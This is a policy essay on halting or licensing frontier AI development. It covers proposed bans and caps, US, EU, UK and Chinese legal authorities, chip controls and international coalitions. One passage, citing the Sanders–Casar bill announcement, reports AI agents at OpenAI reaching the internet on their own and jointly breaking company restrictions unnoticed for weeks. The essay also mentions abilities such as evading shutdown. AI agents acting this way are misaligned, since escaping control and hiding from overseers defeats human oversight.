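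Aguirre's licensing requirements depend on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with none faces no requirements. A system with one, such as a self-driving car, might need a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment. If a system has two, the developer must also register the training and submit the system to independent audits before deploying it. A system with all three needs approval of its safety and security plan before training begins, and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Anything above the computing caps is forbidden.

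Aguirre gave GPT-4 as an example of strong generality without the other two properties. The agents of December 2026, which often finish a day's skilled software work alone, look strong in all three. If so, the leading laboratories would need approval to train their next models even far below the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the approval requirement might now restrict them more than the cap would.

Since regulators take time to set up, Aguirre would have legislators immediately raise liability for AI with all three properties. Liability would be strict, so developers would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless, and a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and board members could face personal liability, including criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid strict liability by keeping a system weak, narrow or passive,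 by using at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or by showing that the system is safe. The threat of lawsuits might well make companies more careful about ordinary harms, but it would do much less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre accepts that preventing large-scale risks will ultimately take regulation.

### Preparing without a halt

In their appendix on what governments can do today, Scher and colleagues give most of the work to officials. They want governments to locate AI chips, including those in unannounced data centres, and find out how smugglers move them. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is forty times the number that could train GPT-4 in three months. A good place to start is the sales records of chipmakers and distributors, which a government can demand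 from domestic companies without foreign help.

Laboratories' only new duty would be to tell key officials in confidence about advances that could affect the economy or national security. A team from several parts of the US government would write a standard method for assessing American and foreign models. It would also identify important milestones in AI development and prepare a response to each in advance. A separate agency would study particular dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A body led by the White House would coordinate this work, and agencies would rehearse for incidents.

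The appendix also asks governments to avoid steps that would make a treaty harder, such as building covert data centres. This might be the hardest item on the list to follow, since a military that expects a race has good reasons to hide its computers.

These preparations cost little compared with a halt, and people who oppose a halt could support nearly all of them. But the assessment team could see a laboratory pass a dangerous milestone and have no power to stop it. Carrying out the responses it prepared would require a law, closer to what ControlAI or Aguirre proposes.

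### Lobbying for national laws

Under ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, supporters design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. They then explain these policies to everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position.

ControlAI first tried the method on British lawmakers. In under three months, more than twenty parliamentarians from different parties publicly backed the campaign, more than one in three of those it briefed. These figures imply that it briefed about sixty of Parliament's well over a thousand members. The success rate is high for such an alarming message, although lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more receptive than those who don't. The supporters acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which commits them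 to much less than a ban.

The group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States and has set out to persuade the British government to adopt the British one. Its account of the campaign lists the drafts and endorsements, but no bill or motion before either legislature. A British law would matter more than the country's size suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a licensing rule would cover its work there.

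### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill closest to Phase 0 comes from Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March, Sanders had introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would have stopped construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. Judging by its title, that bill would have left companies free to train any AI system in their existing data centres.

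*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July incident in which more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quote past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if safeguards fell behind, and say the bill would hold the companies to them.

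The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it to include any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have banned AGI too. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as AGI, so the ban could have covered a product that was already out.

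The bill text sets a higher threshold. It covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The "most domains or tasks" threshold is still much lower than the one the halt plans set for superintelligence, and it depends on which domains the government counts. A model that excels at mathematics and programming but does poorly at ordinary office work could be legal under one list of domains and illegal under another. The test for destructive ability avoids this problem, but nobody can safely check for that ability by letting a system try to use it.

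Besides the permanent ban, the bill would impose an immediate but temporary pause on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. That threshold is half the estimate for GPT-4 and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, but ten times the MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could keep training models of that size under the bill but not under the MIRI agreement.

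The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would therefore want the department running as soon as possible, which reverses their usual incentive to keep a regulator short of resources. This condition would also give an impatient administration a reason to fill the posts quickly and write clear but weak rules. After the pause, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and oversee the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

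People who break the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. It contains no treaty text, and the ban would not depend on what other countries did, so American negotiators could not threaten to resume development as they could under Aguirre's pause. But a permanent ban would be better evidence that Washington was not using the talks to get ahead. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the two countries leading in AI could do the same (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders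 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind software engineer acting in a personal capacity. It was still unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

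## Does existing law let a government order a halt?

Unless Congress passes the Sanders bill or something like it, a president who wanted a halt would have to find the authority in older statutes. Suppose the White House made Aguirre's request mandatory and ordered every developer in the United States to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies might obey for a few weeks, but if one sued, it would probably win, because Congress has never given presidents a general power to stop American companies from training AI on their own computers.

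Presidents have little power to act without a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews the laws a government lawyer might try to use. It concludes that they can't support a full system for licensing AI development, though several could support parts of one.

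### Emergency economic powers

Presidents who declare an emergency usually rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. They must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. They may then regulate or prohibit a wide range of dealings, including the use of property, if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property.

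President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the act doesn't allow this. The ruling weakens the legal case for a training halt only somewhat. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that taxing is a different kind of power from any that IEEPA lists. The act does list prohibiting, so the government could at least argue that a halt uses a power Congress named.

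The foreign conditions are much harder to meet. When an American company trains a model in Texas on chips it owns, no foreign property is involved in any ordinary sense. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but owning shares doesn't normally give someone an interest in a company's individual computers. Treasury officials read "interest" broadly when they enforce sanctions, but the justices wouldn't read "regulate" to cover tariffs, and they seem unlikely to accept a reading of "interest" that covers most of American industry.

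IEEPA is better suited to narrower measures. A president could plausibly use it to stop foreign customers from training large models in American data centres. A president might also be able to use it to block imports of AI chips from Taiwan, which would limit new clusters but leave existing ones running.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing to a literal off switch in American law. In an emergency, it lets a president shut down devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could arguably include most of the computers in data centres, but no president has ever used the power. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) dismiss both this act and IEEPA as grounds even for requiring companies to submit models for review.

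### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 has the broadest wording. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. Chips are materials and data centres are facilities, so officials could try to allocate chips only to companies that meet licensing rules. The Institute for Law & AI adds that officials could order the other companies to put different work ahead of training dangerous models.

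This would be an unprecedented use of the act. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium, but governments have barely used it since, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Recent presidents have mostly invoked the act to get more of something, such as masks, vaccines and, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), petrol and diesel. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, he too wanted more AI, demanding the company's models without its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

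The government could cite a precedent for using this kind of power to stop an industry. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to close so that miners and machinery could go to copper and other metals the military needed. It acted under wartime statutes that Congress later used as a model for the DPA. But a training halt would not be meant to increase production elsewhere, as the mine closures were, so the government's lawyers would have to argue that preventing a disaster is itself national defence.

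Legal writers disagree about how much the DPA allows. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* proposed in 2024 that the White House use it, along with IEEPA, to deal with AI's challenges. Ball and Frazier doubt that it even lets officials demand a model for testing. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool under an ever wider definition of national defence. That complaint partly supports the government's case, because Congress itself widened the definition. If a court upheld a training halt under any current law, it would probably be the DPA, but the chance of a court doing so looks well below 50%.

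### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

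The order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the responsible bureau told a House committee the order needed no review by other agencies. Congress has also exempted actions under the act from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court.

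It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, but adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which it presumably thought necessary. No court settled the question, because Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

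A training halt faces a more basic problem, since a company that trains a model in Virginia and keeps it there exports nothing. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States still counts as an export to that person's home country, so a licence requirement on model weights could shut many foreign researchers out of their own projects. This would slow the laboratories considerably, but a company with enough American staff could continue training.

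### Secrecy and free speech

The Atomic Energy Act gives the US government unusual control over private research. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Act doesn't cover AI training methods. A president can't simply classify them either, because the ordinary classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

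In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that Congress could copy the nuclear rules for dangerous AI research. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict some research, so the paper is partly an attempt to find out whether American courts would allow such restrictions. Mark and Scher conclude that secrecy rules would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

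The closest precedent dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. Six months later the government dropped the case because newspapers had printed similar information, and no higher court ruled on the case.

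Supporters of research limits can cite this case as evidence that a judge will silence a publisher if the danger is grave enough. But the judge had a statute that specifically covered the information, and few people doubted that hydrogen bombs worked. A judge asked to suppress a paper on training algorithms would hear respected experts disagree about whether it was dangerous at all. The government would also have to win before anyone copied the paper.

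A cap on training is much easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing, because it limits what companies do with their chips, regardless of what their models output. Computer code can be protected speech. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that export rules on publishing the source code of Daniel Bernstein's encryption program violated the First Amendment. But the case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher think the protection probably covers algorithms and not weights, which people can't read. Companies could argue that training is also protected because it involves editorial choices about what a model will express. Rozenshtein considers that question unsettled, but the argument seems stronger against an order to change a model's values than against a limit on FLOP.

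### Major questions and compensation

Under the "major questions" doctrine, a government that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The power to stop the largest training runs would surely be important enough for the doctrine to apply. But only three justices in the six-justice majority in the tariff case relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

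This would hardly help an order under IEEPA or export law, because such an order would probably fail on an ordinary reading of the statute too. It matters more for the DPA, whose wording is broad enough to cover a halt if judges take it literally. The three dissenters in the tariff case were willing to read an emergency statute generously, so the government would need two more votes. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a DPA order to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

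Even a lawful halt might cost the government money, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Courts are less likely to require payment when the government restricts how owners use their property than when it seizes the property. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to compensate the gold mine owners because the government had never taken possession of the mines. AI companies would have a weaker claim than the mine owners, because they could still use their chips to run existing models and train smaller ones.

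Confiscating or destroying the chips would be different. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of an H100 at about $31,000, so taking 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3 billion. The federal government could afford that, and a claim for compensation wouldn't normally stop the seizure itself. Model weights would be harder to price, because their owner would demand the profits the model might have earned and the government would reply that nobody has a right to profit from something that endangers the public.

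### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers have a power that looks more like an emergency halt than anything in American law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them prohibit specified activities by regulation if an emergency is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and within thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers didn't use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A slowly growing risk from AI would probably not count as "about to happen", so they would do better to ask Parliament for a new law. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week, and British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament.

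The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The European Commission must review the list of bans every year, but adding to it requires a new law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve. The original act took about three years to pass. The Commission can change a separate list of "high-risk" uses without a new law, but companies may continue those uses under strict conditions.

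The act also has special rules for general models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as Aguirre's register. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, then assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers apply to models on the European market. The act exempts research and development before release, so a company could train a superintelligence in Europe and break few of these rules as long as it kept the system in the laboratory.

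China's rules also apply mainly at release. If a generative AI service offered to the public could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms, but the 2023 rules exempt research that isn't offered to the public. That may change. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* reports that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which presumably includes training.

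The gap in the written rules matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because officials can tell a handful of companies to stop and no company is likely to defeat the central government in court. China could therefore probably impose a halt faster than the US, the EU or the UK, and it could impose or lift one quietly.

### What could start without Congress

A president's legally safest first step is to let the companies agree on a pause. Competitors who jointly decide to hold back a product normally risk antitrust suits, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects those that join a voluntary agreement with the president's approval. The Institute for Law & AI specifically mentions agreements to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, so this option seems more realistic than it did in 2024,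 but any company can still leave the agreement.

A president could also refuse federal contracts to companies that train above a cap. The Institute thinks courts would probably uphold AI safety conditions in contracts, although several appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to require contractors to vaccinate their staff on a similar basis. A company could avoid the condition by giving up government work.

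| Measure | Could a president start it alone? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Yes | The DPA protects an approved agreement from antitrust suits |
| Testing before release | Yes, if voluntary | An executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days of government review |
| Register of large training runs | Probably | Biden used the DPA's information-gathering power for this, and no court ruled on it |
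| Built-in controls on exported chips | Yes | Commerce could make them a condition of export licences |
| Built-in controls on chips used at home | No | No current law clearly allows it |
| Binding cap or licences for training | No | Only the DPA comes close |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | Congress would have to define and prohibit it |
| Secrecy for private AI research | No | Even a new statute might violate the First Amendment |

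Aguirre's second step, licensing by executive order, therefore depends on law that mostly doesn't exist. The June 2026 order on testing disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticises it for leaving a workable framework optional. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how optional it is, since a company that stays out might receive an export letter like Anthropic's. Such threats can work for a while without a court ever approving them. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. But Anthropic was giving up only a few weeks of sales, and a company facing years without a new model would have far more reason to go to court.

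A carefully written statute could fix most of this. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so Congress would need to let an agency lower a training cap quickly as algorithms improve. Companies would also need to know the rules in advance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for public criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal, none of which Anthropic had when the letter arrived. Until Congress acts, a president can get a voluntary pause and probably a register, and can use both to show legislators what a binding cap would cover.

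## How are other countries brought in, and work kept from moving abroad?

A national ban takes effect before any treaty does, and companies can legally do the same work abroad until other countries adopt their own bans. ControlAI's plan starts with national laws and so accepts this gap. If most of the work moved abroad before other countries followed, the first country to halt would lose its AI industry and be in about as much danger as before.

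### What can move

AI development depends on money, computing power, existing models and skilled people, and some of these move much faster than others. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| What moves | How fast | What a government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hours | Impose security rules on laboratories and require export licences | Nobody can recall a leaked copy |
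| Money | Days | Limit investment in foreign AI companies | Foreign investors can replace it |
| Cloud contracts | Days or weeks, if a foreign data centre has spare chips | Forbid its own companies to train above the cap anywhere | Officials can't easily see what runs on foreign chips |
| Researchers | Weeks or months | Ban help for forbidden projects, and fund other jobs | The ban has little hold on people who never plan to return |
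| Chips | Weeks to ship, but a year or more to build a large data centre | Control exports and track each chip | Smuggling |

The United States has more of these tools than any other government, mostly because it wanted to hold back China. Its foreign direct product rules require a licence for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including some chipmaking equipment, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Since 2022 the Commerce Department has barred Americans from helping advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and many American engineers there stopped work within days of the rule. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred American investors from backing Chinese companies that develop AI trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

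The investment rule covers only China, so a laboratory that moved to the Gulf could still raise money in New York. To support a halt, Congress or the president would have to extend such rules to every country without a matching ban, and allies might not help. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest with China, and both still resist controls on what their own citizens may do. A country like Britain has no comparable power over foreign factories and could regulate little beyond its own companies and citizens.

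Renting chips abroad is probably the easiest way around a national cap, since the company ships nothing and its staff can stay at home. The simplest remedy is to apply the cap to the company instead of the data centre, so that an American firm must stay within it no matter whose chips it uses. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues address the international version of this problem with the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happens on its own territory.

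### Evidence from earlier bans

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent because mining, like AI training, takes warehouses full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021. The government cracked down in May and June, and by July China's measured share was zero. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and worldwide mining had regained its old level by about the end of the year. By January 2022, the Centre estimated that China again had roughly a fifth of all mining, presumably in secret.

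An AI training cluster would be harder to move than cryptocurrency mining machines, which work independently and can be plugged in wherever power is cheap. A large training run needs thousands of chips on a fast network, and American companies need a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. Still, other countries took in the banned mining within months because it was profitable, and much of it continued in secret at home. Regulators should probably expect a national AI ban to push some work abroad and some into hiding.

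Software work moves abroad more easily than hardware. In the 1990s American law restricted exports of strong encryption, so in 1999 the American company RSA set up an Australian subsidiary to sell it. The subsidiary was built around two local programmers whose code American law didn't cover. A ban on AI research in one country would have the same problem, since a few people abroad can develop a better training method on modest hardware.

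The best evidence about researchers comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, gave many of them civilian work, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a model. In a study published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About one in five said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less willing. This is only moderate evidence that the grants prevented emigration, because many people who would consider a job abroad never take one.

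The number of people to keep employed is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. Paying all 5,000 a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. But money might have less effect on them than it had on the Russians, because many are already rich and some want to build superintelligence for its own sake.

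Under the draft's "do-not-assist" rule, no one from a member country could fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the rule. It also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the United States already does for staff at some scientific institutions.

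### How much time does a partial halt buy?

Scher and colleagues estimated six months for an American pause and perhaps a couple of years for a joint pause with China. They based these estimates on 2025 rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

The latest ranking from the same company, Artificial Analysis, makes the American lead look large. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports scores of 65 for the top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the top Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the company revised its tests in October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. By contrast, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. *China narrowing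 AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October.

None of these numbers converts directly into months. On an easy test, two models can both score near the top even if one is far more capable. The revised Artificial Analysis tests seem more relevant to a halt because they include more real software engineering and scientific research, which a model would need for speeding up AI development.

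Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag may be as long as nine months. These figures depend on method, because companies release models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods: counting back to the American model just above the Chinese one, counting back to the one just below it, or fitting smooth curves to both countries' progress. Seven to nine months seems a fair guess for late 2026, which makes MIRI's estimate slightly low but about right.

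A pause can gain more or less time than the lag between countries. Suppose American companies stop when they are two years from a dangerous system, with Chinese companies seven months behind. If the Chinese companies keep their speed, they build it after 31 months, when the Americans would have built it after 24, so the pause gains seven months. If they slow by a third once they catch up and have no American model to copy, the last two years of work take them three, and the pause gains 19 months. But if someone takes the American weights to Beijing in the first week, the pause might gain nothing.

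Security at the laboratories could matter as much to a unilateral pause as the size of the lead. There may soon be better evidence about how fast Chinese companies advance without American help. 祁 says American companies are trying to limit the spread of their capabilities to rivals, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own methods.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, the United States would gain more time by halting late than by halting today, but it would also have to guard a model that could do AI research for whoever stole it.

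The estimate of a couple of years for a US–China pause is much less certain. No third country is close to the leaders. In South Korean government figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. But a country outside the pause could build on a good model that anyone can download. In the first months of 2026, the best models with public weights were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

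Some third countries will also have enough chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if a Rubin were no faster than an H100, that cluster could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours and match the compute used to train GPT-4 in just over a week. A country with good researchers and a cluster like that might need less than two years to pass a frozen frontier, while a country without such a cluster might never pass it. The time gained from a US–China pause therefore depends heavily on who can still get chips.

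### A coalition that outsiders want to join

Under the MIRI draft, the founding members stop their own dangerous work and refuse to supply AI chips to any country that stays out. The United States and China couldn't cut off the supply alone. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two Korean companies and one American company make most of the fast memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI chips.

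Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Buying chipmaking machines would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and would need permission to sell them ordinary processors above a fairly modest level of sophistication, including those in most phones and laptops. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with non-members in a similar way.

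Outsiders would keep the chips they already had, but these wear out or become obsolete within a few years. They could also rent chips inside member countries under the coalition's monitoring, though Scher and colleagues would let members end this access too if necessary.

Besides denial, the draft's supporters want to offer members security benefits and access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Poorer countries would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions and visa bans, with sabotage or military action as a last resort. MIRI particularly wants countries with many advanced chips to join, and expects most of them to because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

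MIRI also explains how refusal to join could spread. AI companies in countries outside the coalition would have no compliance costs, so they could undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave. Members might secretly move forbidden projects to a country that nobody inspects. If a country outside the coalition seemed close to superintelligence, members with their own chips might doubt that anyone could stop it, and so abandon the agreement and join the race.

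Members have to pay to monitor even harmless countries outside the coalition. Suppose each outsider costs the same to monitor and the members split the bill equally. In a world of 195 countries, a coalition of 15 would have 180 outsiders to monitor, so each member would pay the cost of monitoring twelve. With 130 members, each would pay half the cost of monitoring one. Joining early is therefore a bad deal for a small country unless the founders pay most of the bill, as MIRI proposes.

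If the two leading powers first reached an agreement with each other, they could offer other countries a lot. But their terms would make joining risky. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, and during that year hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea, that would mean giving up one of its most important industries. The rule should discourage members from leaving, but it might also discourage the countries whose factories the coalition most needs from joining. Taiwan is a further complication because Beijing doesn't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under nuclear rules.

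Other governments would also have to trust the founders to keep supplying what they promised. Brookings cites the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models to show how exposed other countries are. A country that gave up its own AI projects in return for access would want a guarantee that Washington or Beijing couldn't suddenly cancel. At first, the draft gives only those two a vote on changes to the rules, though they could admit others to the council. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it objected to permanent privileges for a few states, and it might well object to this arrangement too.

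### Can middle powers start without the leaders?

The 2025 paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that doesn't wait for the United States or China to join. The paper considers a country that can't win the race to superintelligence or stop it alone. Such a country may ally itself with one superpower and hope to keep its sovereignty after that superpower wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". That hope depends on the superpower being able to control the superintelligence it builds.

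Members would adopt a verification system such as MIRI's, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and refuse to import outsiders' AI services. They would also agree on a list of dangerous research activities and a penalty for each, rising from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that a superpower couldn't easily single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

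These measures would begin only once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without losing much or provoking anyone. The output condition looks reachable, since the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce around 30% of the world's output at market exchange rates. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India, or four or five countries the size of Brazil. Many of those governments worry more about missing out on AI than about superintelligence, and joining would put them in a trade war with their largest customers.

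The paper predicts that pressure will build as the coalition grows, until each superpower sees that it could badly weaken the other by joining first. This seems plausible only if both already doubt that they can control superintelligence, since winning the race to build it would otherwise make up for almost any temporary loss. The paper acknowledges that even total isolation may fail once superpowers believe superintelligence is within reach, so a coalition that took several years to reach 20% could easily be too late.

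Its main source of leverage would also work slowly. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, optics, materials and memory that the American industry can't quickly replace. If they stopped deliveries, American companies would struggle to expand, but the chips already in their data centres could train several more generations of models before wearing out. Washington could retaliate much faster. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers that didn't include a halt might lead the United States to threaten their supply of advanced chips, their cloud contracts and their security ties. Noetra's planned cluster, for example, depends on Nvidia. Announcing penalties together wouldn't stop Washington from offering the most vulnerable member a separate deal.

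Many of the governments concerned have already aligned themselves, at least partly, with the United States. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, warning that signatories can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter, but a coalition meant to halt American AI would surely conflict with those expectations.

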